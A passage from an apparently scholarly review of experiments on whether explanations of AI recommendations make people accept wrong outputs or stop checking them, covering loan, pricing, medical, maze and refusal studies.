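When people did learn that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers, they were more likely to override it. Altiorem reports a shift of 7.4 points towards equal treatment of the two borrowers. Contrary to the closure hypothesis, the explanation led people to reconsider the decision because it gave them something to object to. Participants with a repayment bonus seem to have anticipated this. They wanted the AI's answer without a reason that might stop them from acting on it, which Chan describes as willful ignorance.

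Other participants disapproved of this. They could pay a small sum to cut the bonus of someone who had made a selfish choice, and they imposed penalties 51 per cent higher on people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had played a part.

The lending experiment supports the closure hypothesis insofar as it suggests that some people make up their minds before they see any explanation. But these people seem to have wanted a particular answer, which Kruglanski distinguishes from the need for closure. They already had a profitable answer and avoided information that might undermine it.

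More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the bonus accounts for only about nine percentage points of that. With one borrower rated under 10 per cent and the other over 90, many may have felt there was little to explain. Others may not have bothered to click. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), only 7 of 16 users opened explanations that they had to ask for. Another group, who were shown the first page automatically, gave it about as much attention as the users who had chosen to open it. Some people who don't ask for an explanation will evidently read one if it is shown to them.

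### Undervaluing a useful explanation

A second experiment by Chan removed the moral question. Participants earned money for correctly guessing whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the AI rated the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the rating, under a procedure designed to make an honest answer their best choice.

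They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional certificate, which is no sign of unreliability. This should have made the explanation worth more, because participants needed it to find out whether the gap had caused the rating. If it had, they would know that the AI had misread the gap and could disregard the warning, but if something else had caused the rating, the warning would still stand.

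Yet the amount people were willing to pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose by 23.7 per cent only when the experimenter guided them through the logic. Chan attributes the fall to a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people did not work out what they would do under each possible explanation. Another possibility is closure, where someone who had worried about the employment gap now has a satisfying story about it and may feel that nothing is left to ask. The effect of the guidance fits both accounts, because the guidance taught people the reasoning and also reminded them that the question was open, much as the message about bathrooms did in the house-price study.

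Either way, the people who skipped this explanation would have made better decisions if they had read it. They did worse because they weren't interested enough in reasons, whereas under the hypothesis people do worse because reasons satisfy them too easily.

### What eye-tracking adds

Time on a page and the choice to open an explanation don't reveal what people look at. Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence, as does the mouse-tracking in the innovation-screening experiment discussed later.

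Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then change the doses. They looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per scenario against 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the sample was too small to show whether this difference was real.

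The physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. People can evidently value having an explanation without using it much, as we would expect if its presence reassures them.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured where 16 hospital nurses and ward managers looked while reviewing changes that an AI had suggested to a shift plan. Each person judged six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. With reasons, the median share of gaze on the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, and the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. People accepted almost the same number of suggestions, an average of 4.50 out of six with reasons and 4.44 without.

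The researchers conclude that the reasons replaced independent checking and served as a "reassurance cue". This goes further than the data. The area they counted as advice included the reasons, so extra text would draw some gaze there and lower the plan's share even if people checked just as carefully. They found no reliable change in the absolute time spent on either area, and they did not compare how many bad suggestions went uncaught. Three participants missed the reasons entirely, so the reasons could not have reassured or informed them.

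An explanation can also prompt people to look at the evidence again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 clinically trained participants looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could open a card that named the region of the image to inspect and the signs to look for there.

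When the AI was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between the AI's advice and the image 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for those without the card. They also looked at the image for longer, 5.12 seconds against 4.26, although this was about the same share of their total time. They adopted the wrong advice without any recorded check in 31.0 per cent of cases, compared with 37.5 per cent for the other group, but this comparison is less reliable because opening the card itself counted as a check.

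Han and colleagues caution that frequent glances can also reflect uncertainty or a more demanding interface. Participants with the card rejected wrong advice slightly more often (56.5 per cent of cases against 51.2), but the researchers do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. Still, the extra looking was greatest when the AI was wrong, which is when checking is most useful. The card gave people a place to look but no argument for the AI's answer, so it made checking easier without giving them a reason to stop.

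## Whether explanations make people feel they understand more than they do

According to the closure hypothesis, people stop checking because an explanation makes them feel that they understand. This feeling is harmful only if it grows more than their actual understanding does, so researchers have to measure both. They usually ask people how well they understand something, or how sure they are, and then test them.

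### Loan explanations that people could not use

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure Rozenblit and Keil used for zippers and can openers. Participants played private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. As an explanation, the table showed facts that raised the estimate in red and facts that lowered it in blue. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points. The colours came from Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the facts behind it.

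The colours explained the model's prediction for one loan at a time. Because the model combined 100 decision trees, a fact could count heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Participants had to work out the general pattern themselves, and could load more requests or invent a borrower to see what the model predicted.

In one version of the study, 107 crowd workers went through five stages alone. They studied the predictions without colours for five minutes, then with colours for up to ten. Next they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 (could name the facts the model used) to 7 (knew how much each value counted and how the values interacted). In the other version, 40 people from a university mailing list skipped the first stage and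 did the rest on a video call with a moderator.

| Average self-rated understanding after | Crowd workers | Moderated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| Seeing the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing their own account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering the test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the crowd workers' ratings by 0.42 points, and about half of the workers moved up by at least one level. But the crowd workers answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the moderated group answered 2.85 correctly. Guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers.

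The moderated participants lowered their ratings once they had to write an account of the model, as people did in the original experiments. The crowd workers didn't significantly lower theirs until they saw their scores. They also spent only 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 for the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues think the crowd workers relied on quick impressions and didn't notice the gaps in their knowledge. The closure hypothesis predicts roughly this for people in a hurry, but the two groups also differed in how they were recruited and whether anybody was watching them.

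Six participants in moderated sessions thought aloud as they worked. Some built rules from a few striking cases, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered. Participants usually looked harder when a case did not fit. One noticed an unusually strong effect, realised that the facts interacted, and began a deeper analysis. This fits Nguyen's idea that people keep thinking while something remains unclear.

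People in the study overrated their understanding after seeing explanations, but the explanations may not have been the main cause. The crowd workers already rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any colours. Everyone saw the colours second, so extra time with the table could explain the small rise in ratings. Everyone also took the test after seeing the explanations, so the colours may have improved real understanding too. The participants had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the study can't show whether overrating their understanding would have led them to miss an error.

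### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A rating of 4.75 out of 7 and a score of 2.66 out of 8 are on different scales, which makes it hard to say how large the illusion is. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for confidence as a percentage. A loan officer who expects to get 75 per cent of her predictions right, but gets 50 per cent right, is overconfident by 25 percentage points. In general, if person $i$ expects to get $\mu_i$ per cent of $N$ cases right, and $t_{j,i}$ is 1 when they get case $j$ right and 0 when they do not, then

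$$\text{overconfidence}_i = \mu_i - \frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} t_{j,i}.$$

Psychologists distinguish calibration, the match between a person's overall confidence and overall accuracy, from resolution, which means being surer of the cases they get right than of those they get wrong. The loan officer could correctly expect to get two of three cases right, and so be perfectly calibrated, while feeling most doubtful about one of the two she got right. Resolution matters more for checking because it lets her pick out which file to reopen.

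Von Zahn and colleagues, in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, used this approach with 149 German estate agents. For each of four apartments, the agents could predict the listing price themselves or hand the task to an AI, without seeing the AI's price or being able to change their minds. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10 per cent of the listing price. Before they started, one of two randomly assigned groups saw charts of how the AI's price depended on features such as living space and year of construction, with three worked examples. The other group saw the examples and the AI's prices for them, but no explanation.

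In a second experiment, 152 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether 30 borrowers had repaid their loans. The researchers had recruited 200 people but excluded those who were inattentive.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agents: expected accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Estate agents: actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Estate agents: overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
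| Estate agents: cases handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Finance workers: overconfidence | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Finance workers: cases handed to the AI | 53.5% | 59.1% |

Explanations brought confidence closer to accuracy in both experiments. The agents who saw the charts did not price apartments significantly better, but they had a more realistic idea of how badly they would do. This is evidence against the hypothesis that explanations make people overconfident.

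The agents also made better choices about which apartments to price themselves. Their average error on those fell from about €478,000 to €290,000, though the researchers found no sign that they had learned from the charts to price apartments better. They seem to have handed the AI the ones they would have got badly wrong. The average error over all the apartments fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. It would have been about €114,000 if the AI had priced every apartment, so the agents were still keeping too many.

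The loan experiment also measured people's confidence in each case. Von Zahn and colleagues had already tested the loans on other people, who were right 46.2 per cent of the time on the hard loans and 80.5 per cent on the easy ones. Explanations lowered confidence from 67.5 to 61.0 per cent on the hard loans and from 69.8 to 66.2 per cent on the easy ones. Confidence therefore distinguished easy loans from hard ones better, but still poorly. It was 2.3 points higher on the easy loans without explanations and 5.2 points higher with them, whereas accuracy was 34 points higher. People also became more underconfident about the easy loans, which is a drawback if they hand over cases they would have judged well.

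The benefit came mainly from participants who said that the AI's way of judging loans differed from their own. Those who saw a close match hardly changed, apart from a slight rise in confidence on the easy loans. If a coherent explanation were enough to make people feel sure of an answer, those who recognised their own reasoning in it should have become much more confident. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because participants rated the similarity after seeing the explanation, and those who found the AI's logic unfamiliar may have been less sure of themselves anyway.

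But another result from the estate agents fits the worry about false understanding. Agents who saw the charts trusted the AI more, by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, but were no better at guessing what price it would predict. In the researchers' analysis, this extra trust accounted for about 31 per cent of the increase in delegation, compared with 23 per cent for the agents' more accurate view of themselves.

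The experiments also didn't measure the kind of confidence the hypothesis is about, which is how sure people are that an output is right. They recorded how good people thought they were at the task. The AI's predictions stayed hidden, so nobody could check or override one, and an agent who felt unable to handle a case could only hand it over.

### Explanations that people absorbed selectively

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied what people came to believe about the task itself, inferring these beliefs from people's decisions rather than from ratings. In their first experiment, 607 online participants decided whether to invest 10 units of money with a borrower they didn't know. Those who invested received 20 units if the borrower repaid and lost everything otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay, and participants saw ten traits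 for each, including patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers without help. They then made twenty more with an AI's predictions, and some of them also saw how much each of a borrower's traits had counted for or against repayment. Finally, they judged the first ten borrowers again without help, and were not told that these were the same people. Any difference between the first and last rounds shows what they had learned from the AI.

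While the explanations were on the screen, people adopted much of the AI's reasoning. They gave more than three times as much weight to competitiveness and almost twice as much to patience, the two traits the explanations marked as most important. They gave 45 per cent less weight to agreeableness, which had been the most important trait to them but hardly affected the AI's predictions.

People who saw explanations also put 26.8 per cent less weight on the AI's prediction, although both groups thought it about equally accurate. If the explanations had given them closure, they should have been more willing to accept the answer. However, some of the AI's influence may have moved from its answer to its reasons, since these participants now weighed the traits more like the AI did.

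Explanations changed how people judged borrowers in the last round, while predictions without explanations did not. Bauer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 property experts who estimated the prices of real apartments. They concluded that these lasting changes were subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports existing beliefs and discount information that contradicts them. According to von Zahn and colleagues, people revised their view of the task only when the explanations confirmed what they already thought. Misconceptions could therefore persist and even build up. The changed beliefs also affected decisions in related areas.

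This resembles the "freezing" in Kruglanski's theory, but a frozen belief should not change, and these participants strengthened beliefs that the explanations supported. They also changed their view of agreeableness while an explanation contradicted it. They discounted contrary information only in the longer term, which is easier to explain as confirmation bias.

Bauer and colleagues varied only the help that people received, so their study doesn't show freezing. That would have required varying the need for cognitive closure, for example with a deadline or a noisy room, and finding that people under pressure ignored more of the contrary explanations. Some selectivity may be sensible, because someone who isn't sure how good an AI is can reasonably treat a strange explanation as a sign that the AI is wrong. Whatever its cause, selectivity is a problem for checking, because a loan officer who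 shares one of the AI's mistaken beliefs will find it repeated in the explanation and is likely to become surer of it.

The estate agents who saw unfamiliar logic became less confident, while Bauer and colleagues' participants learned little that lasted from explanations that contradicted them. These findings are compatible because the charts made the agents doubt their method without changing how they weighed an apartment's features. The researchers suggest that the kind of explanation also matters. The agents saw an overview of the AI's logic before they started, but Bauer and colleagues' participants saw a separate explanation for each prediction, which may make broad differences harder to notice.

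### Longer text, more confidence

Narrative explanations seem more likely than charts to make people overconfident, because fluent prose is easy to follow. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people judged whether language models' answers were correct.

A 2024 study varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People took in some of the content, since their confidence was lower when the text included a phrase such as "I am not sure".

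Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a more detailed test, but with language models instead of people as readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of up to 200 words for another model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models acted as judges in five tasks, some with the explanations and some without. The explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in any task, although explanations of this kind had scored well for plausibility and coherence in an earlier study.

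In one task, judges estimated how far off a forecast was. They all saw the forecast, the data behind it and the weight of each input. Some also read the explanation for that week, and others read one written for a different week, which served as a placebo.

| What the judges read | Correct estimates | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
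| An explanation for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence whatever it contained, but the evidence for this is weak. The correct explanation raised confidence by only 0.14 points, and the increase with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate experiment on the same task, adding the explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence.

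Another task produced a much larger effect. The researchers falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, so that the forecasts no longer reflected real use. The explanations described these forecasts as if they made sense. Judges without an explanation recognised 30 per cent of the bad forecasts as unreliable, compared with 15 per cent for judges with one. On genuine data, the share of forecasts that judges correctly called reliable rose from 95.0 per cent without explanations to 98.3 per cent with them.

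In the terms of the worked example, d′ barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09, while the criterion moved from −1.08 to −1.58. The judges could tell good forecasts from bad ones about as well as before, but they were more likely to call any forecast reliable. They missed more of the bad forecasts, yet their confidence did not rise significantly in this task, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the problem.

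Lukassen and colleagues present their results as analogues of human behaviour, not as evidence about how people think. They guess that the effect would be larger in people. Many of the people in the student experiment seem to have skipped the explanations, whereas a language model processes its whole prompt.

### Whether feeling informed leads to mistakes

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how a sense of understanding affects decisions. Its 200 online participants classified prices with an AI's help, and some saw which features had influenced the AI's recommendation. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI.

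People who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. But they also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with making the mistake more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected a wrong answer by following good advice.

If finding an AI transparent is close to feeling that one understands it, that feeling seems to have protected people from mistakes, while the harm came through trust and feeling less responsible. This favours the trust account over the closure account. The shift in responsibility could still fit Kruglanski's theory, because people who feel less responsible for a decision may be content to stop thinking about it sooner. However, Matschak and colleagues controlled only whether people saw explanations, so the links between transparency, trust, responsibility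 and mistakes are correlations.

### What a direct measure of closure would need

Confidence and self-rated understanding don't measure whether a person has reached closure. An estate agent can stop working on an apartment's price by leaving it to the AI, without feeling confident about the price. A doctor may be confident in a diagnosis and still order another test because the hospital requires it. A direct measure of closure would have to record when people stop looking.

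One way to test whether explanations make people stop checking too early is to put useful evidence within easy reach, such as an applicant's original file one click away, and record whether people open it after reading the explanation and before deciding. Some of the AI's outputs would have to be wrong in ways that the file reveals, so that researchers could count the errors people missed by stopping early. They would also need to test what people had understood, to distinguish those who saved time because the explanation had correctly answered their question from those who only felt informed.

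Asking people directly whether the matter feels settled is less reliable, partly because the question may make them reconsider. Researchers could ask only some participants and see whether the others open the file less often.

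## Whether people who want firm answers respond differently

If explanations discourage people from checking AI outputs by satisfying a wish for closure, they should have the largest effect on people who strongly want closure. To test this, researchers would measure each participant's need for cognitive closure with a questionnaire, show explanations to a random half, and see whether the explanations change high scorers' behaviour more than low scorers'. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with explanations of AI answers. The closest study is about AI systems that decline to answer.

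### Answers, false answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 US adults to rate an AI's responses to 18 general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a correct answer and a hallucination (a plausible but false answer) for each question. One group saw nine of each. In the other four groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals. In two of these groups, the AI gave a short reason for each refusal, either that it had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

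The study varied refusals and the reasons for them but not explanations of the AI's answers, so it can't show whether explanations affect people with a strong need for cognitive closure more than others.

Before the task, participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Their average score was 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table below, low and high mean one standard deviation below and above that average. The figures are point differences on five-point rating scales.

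| | Low need for cognitive closure | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: answers minus refusals | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| Satisfaction: correct minus hallucinated answers | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Perceived accuracy: correct minus hallucinated answers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Satisfaction with all responses: reasons for refusals minus no reasons | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Nahar and colleagues expected high scorers to prefer answers to refusals by a wider margin than other participants, because even a false answer settles the question, but they found no such difference. Participants at every level were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, although they rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers. One explanation for the lack of difference may be that refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2 on a satisfaction scale that starts at 1, so high scorers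 could hardly have rated them lower than everyone else did. A refusal is also of little use to anyone, whatever their personality.

People who scored high on wanting firm answers saw less difference in accuracy between correct and hallucinated answers, which is the result most relevant to overreliance. It suggests that they judge answers less critically. But the researchers measured this trait rather than assigning it, so another difference between high and low scorers, such as education, may explain the result. Participants also had nothing to decide and no way to look anything up, so their ratings don't show how much they would have checked the answers.

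High scorers also rated the system that never refused 0.41 points better overall than the systems that sometimes refused. The other participants showed no significant difference.

When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. The researchers had assigned the reasons themselves, so "I found conflicting information" did not describe anything the AI had found. People were still more satisfied, much as Langer's participants accepted empty excuses.

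The effect of reasons on satisfaction with the refusals themselves did not depend significantly on people's need for cognitive closure. This is a more direct test of the closure hypothesis than the last row of the table, where reasons went with higher satisfaction among people with an average or high need for closure but not among those with a low one. That row averages satisfaction over all the responses, including answers that came with no reason.

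### What the questionnaire measures

The six statements come from a 15-item scale by the psychologists Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes the whole scale. The six leave out the statements closest to the hypothesis, those about being impatient to solve a problem and forming a view without consulting many opinions. They include one about enjoying a consistent routine, so an orderly person could score fairly high in the refusal study even if they usually look things up.

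Another of the six items is about feeling uncomfortable when one doesn't understand why something happened. It is the closest the scale comes to measuring a wish for explanations, but it may not belong with the rest. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), an experiment on how an AI's framing of group identity affects willingness to help immigrants, used all 15 items. In a statistical analysis of which items went together, this one did not fit with any of the others, and the researchers dropped it. This is one item in one sample, but it is a reason to doubt that wanting to know why is the same as wanting a firm answer, and the hypothesis about AI explanations assumes that a reason satisfies the wish for an answer.

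### Need for cognition as a partial substitute

In studies of explanations, several researchers have measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It is related to need for cognitive closure, the desire for a firm answer, since Kruglanski holds that people want closure less when they enjoy a problem. But a scientist may love hard thinking because she badly wants the answer, and someone who avoids effort may be happy to leave a question open.

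The two traits also differ in what a result would mean. If explanations led people with a low need for cognition to accept more wrong outputs, they might have felt that the matter was settled, as the closure hypothesis says, or they might have found checking too tiresome to be worth it, as the cost-of-checking account says.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 online participants approve or reject loan applications. Some worked without AI, while others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, stated as 83 per cent. Four further groups also saw an explanation: similar past applications, a chart of how much each fact counted, a rule, or examples of how the application would have to change to get a different prediction. Participants practised on eight loans with feedback, then decided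 eight more without feedback. The AI was right on five of the second eight.

The researchers split participants at the median into 143 with a low need for cognition and 145 with a high one. They expected high scorers to use the explanations better and find the task easier, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the decisions (p = 0.47). Using the exact scores instead of two groups did not change these results.

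This result doesn't rule out a modest effect. If low scorers got 60 per cent of the loans right, the data are compatible with about 56 to 65 per cent for high scorers. Accuracy can also stay the same while people catch fewer errors, as in the worked example. A more useful test of the closure hypothesis would have compared how often each group accepted the AI's wrong predictions with and without an explanation.

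Cau and Spano also asked participants to rank what had mattered to their decisions. They expected people with a low need for cognition to rank the AI's prediction and confidence above the explanation, but both groups ranked the applicant's details first and the explanation second. If people who dislike effortful thinking had mostly ignored the explanations, they would probably have ranked them last, though people are not always accurate about what influenced them.

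The AI's stated confidence had a much larger effect than need for cognition. The odds that participants would agree with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it was confident, and they found those decisions easier. Yet only half of the confident predictions for the eight loans were right, compared with three of the four unconfident ones. The effect on agreement fits the closure hypothesis, because a high confidence figure makes an answer look firmer. It also fits the simpler explanation that people treat a confidence figure as good evidence, which it usually is.

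### An effect in opposite directions

A later analysis by Cau and Spano (2025), *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, did find a difference between high and low scorers. They combined data from 146 participants in the loan study and 96 in their own earlier study, in which people screened job applicants. They compared explanations of the individual case, such as a chart of what counted for and against an applicant, with general accounts of how the model works, such as rules.

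Cau and Spano looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Explanations of the individual case led to less overreliance than general explanations among people with a low need for cognition, but to more among people with a high need for cognition. They suggest that concrete reasons help less analytical people resist a doubtful answer, while more analytical people engage with the reasons and persuade themselves to accept it. If that is right, the people most at risk went wrong by thinking about the explanation, whereas according to the closure hypothesis, people go wrong because they stop thinking.

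The evidence for this pattern is thin. It rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041, and the effect could be anywhere from negligible to enormous. The job study alone found no difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or overreliance. Cau and Spano call the new analysis confirmatory, but they had already analysed both sets of data. They also left out the participants who saw no explanation, so the analysis shows only that one kind of explanation may work differently from another.

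A music recommendation study comes closer to the hypothesis, though its task had no wrong answers. Millecamp and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they put together, and people with a high need for cognition less confident. A 2020 follow-up found no such effect. Cau and Spano, who review both studies, note that users had to open the explanations in 2019, whereas in 2020 they were always on screen. Need for cognition has also made a difference in some experiments with cognitive forcing, meaning designs that make people think before or while they see the AI's answer.

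### Other personality traits

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) measured neither trait in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, but they did measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They wanted to check an earlier study by Nimmo and colleagues, which found no significant relationship between personality and how people used explanations while classifying hate speech.

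The 149 participants, who had passed a short test on machine learning, guessed whether eight people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged the same eight people again with an AI's prediction and a chart of the facts behind it. The researchers chose borderline cases, and the AI was right about half of them.

In linear models, which assume that an outcome rises or falls steadily with a trait, personality alone did not predict any of the outcomes. The researchers then tried models that allow curved relationships and found some links. For example, people with average conscientiousness gained the most confidence from the AI's help. These analyses were exploratory, and with twelve characteristics, five outcomes and various combinations, some links will look significant by chance. The links with personality concerned trust and confidence. None of the five traits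 predicted how often people followed the AI when it was wrong or ignored it when it was right, but people who knew more about machine learning made these mistakes less often.

Khadar and colleagues showed every participant the same kind of explanation. They had no comparison group that saw only predictions, partly because laws such as the EU AI Act increasingly require explanations. Their results therefore show which people respond differently to AI predictions that come with explanations, but can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

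### A lasting trait and a passing state

All of these studies ask whether a trait changes how people respond, which psychologists call moderation. Let $Y$ be how often a person accepts wrong outputs, let $E$ be 1 if they see explanations and 0 if they do not, and let $T$ be their score on the trait, measured from the average. Then

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 (E \times T).$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the effect of explanations on a person with an average score, and $\beta_3$ is how much that effect changes with each extra point on the trait. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the effect does not depend on the trait.

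An explanation can also create a feeling of closure, and it could do so to the same degree in everyone. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of wrong outputs from 50 to 80 per cent among high and low scorers alike. Then $\beta_3$ is zero, yet a feeling of closure could account for the whole increase.

If explanations had the same effect on people with strong and weak needs for cognitive closure, that would count against Kruglanski's version of the hypothesis, but it would be weaker evidence than it seems, because people with a strong need may also seize on an answer without an explanation. For example, they might accept 75 per cent of wrong outputs without explanations and 85 per cent with them, while people with a weak need might go from 45 to 75 per cent. Explanations would then have a smaller effect on the people who most want closure, even though closure caused the increase in both groups.

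The situation can also hide differences in people's need for cognitive closure. In Kruglanski's theory, a dull task raises that need in everyone, and many of these experiments consist of repetitive judgments by paid online workers. If the task makes everybody want to be finished, a questionnaire about how they usually feel will predict little. Researchers could avoid this by varying the need for closure directly, as Kruglanski, Webster and Klem used a noisy printer to do.

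Finally, small samples make it hard to detect whether people who want firm answers respond differently to explanations. With a median split, researchers estimate the effect of explanations separately for high and low scorers and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses only half the participants, so the estimated difference is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the overall effect, and detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. The loan study had about 48 people in each group, or roughly 24 high scorers and 24 low scorers for each kind of explanation.

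## The maze experiments: explanations that make checking cheaper

Personality explained little about how people used AI advice in the loan and census experiments. The situation may matter more, if people check an answer only when checking seems worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes. They found that an explanation could lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, which makes their study the main counter-example to the closure hypothesis.

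In many earlier experiments, explanations had left overreliance unchanged or increased it. The researchers noticed that checking the explanations in these experiments took about as much effort as doing the task alone. In one, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photo, and the explanation gave the AI's estimate for each ingredient. To check those figures, people had to estimate each ingredient themselves and add up the results, which is no easier than judging the whole meal.

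### The task

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, only one of which was correct. An AI suggested an exit, and the participant made the final choice. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could make it right exactly 80 per cent of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5 per cent of the time, so nobody could gain much by always accepting or always rejecting the AI's suggestions.

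The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake without solving the maze. Another version gave the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves.

Across five studies, 731 online participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. To keep trust from affecting the results, the researchers gave the AI no name, called its answers suggestions and did not say how accurate it was.

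### The results

The table gives estimated differences in overreliance from the researchers' statistical models. A positive number means people accepted more wrong answers in the condition named first. If the interval includes zero, the data don't clearly show a difference.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mazes: no explanation vs highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
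| Medium mazes: no explanation vs highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard mazes: no explanation vs highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium mazes: written directions vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard mazes: written directions vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard mazes: bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates are probably log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and are not percentage points. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer on a hard maze were almost six times as high without the highlighted path as with it.

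Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on either, but it reduced overreliance on hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis it also made people more accurate there, so they were not just rejecting every answer. The written directions were neither better nor worse than no explanation at any difficulty, which is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust an answer.

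The researchers then tried to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. They showed 16 people a path that stopped at the wall and 15 people a path that turned blue after crossing it. The second group accepted no wrong answers. Each person saw only about three wrong answers, so a true acceptance rate of up to roughly 6 per cent would still fit the data. A real system could rarely offer this kind of help, because an AI that could recognise the illegal step would not have suggested that exit.

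In the bonus study, 114 people worked on hard mazes for 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The larger bonus reduced overreliance. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, but Kruglanski's theory could also explain it, since he expects people to want closure less when a mistake would have worse consequences.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's suggestion, and one that paid less but included an explanation. The lower payment changed after each choice until it approached the amount at which the participant valued both options equally. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits, or 2 cents, for the highlighted path than for the written directions. They had accepted fewer wrong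 answers with the path, but their choices don't show whether they gave up credits to catch errors or to save time.

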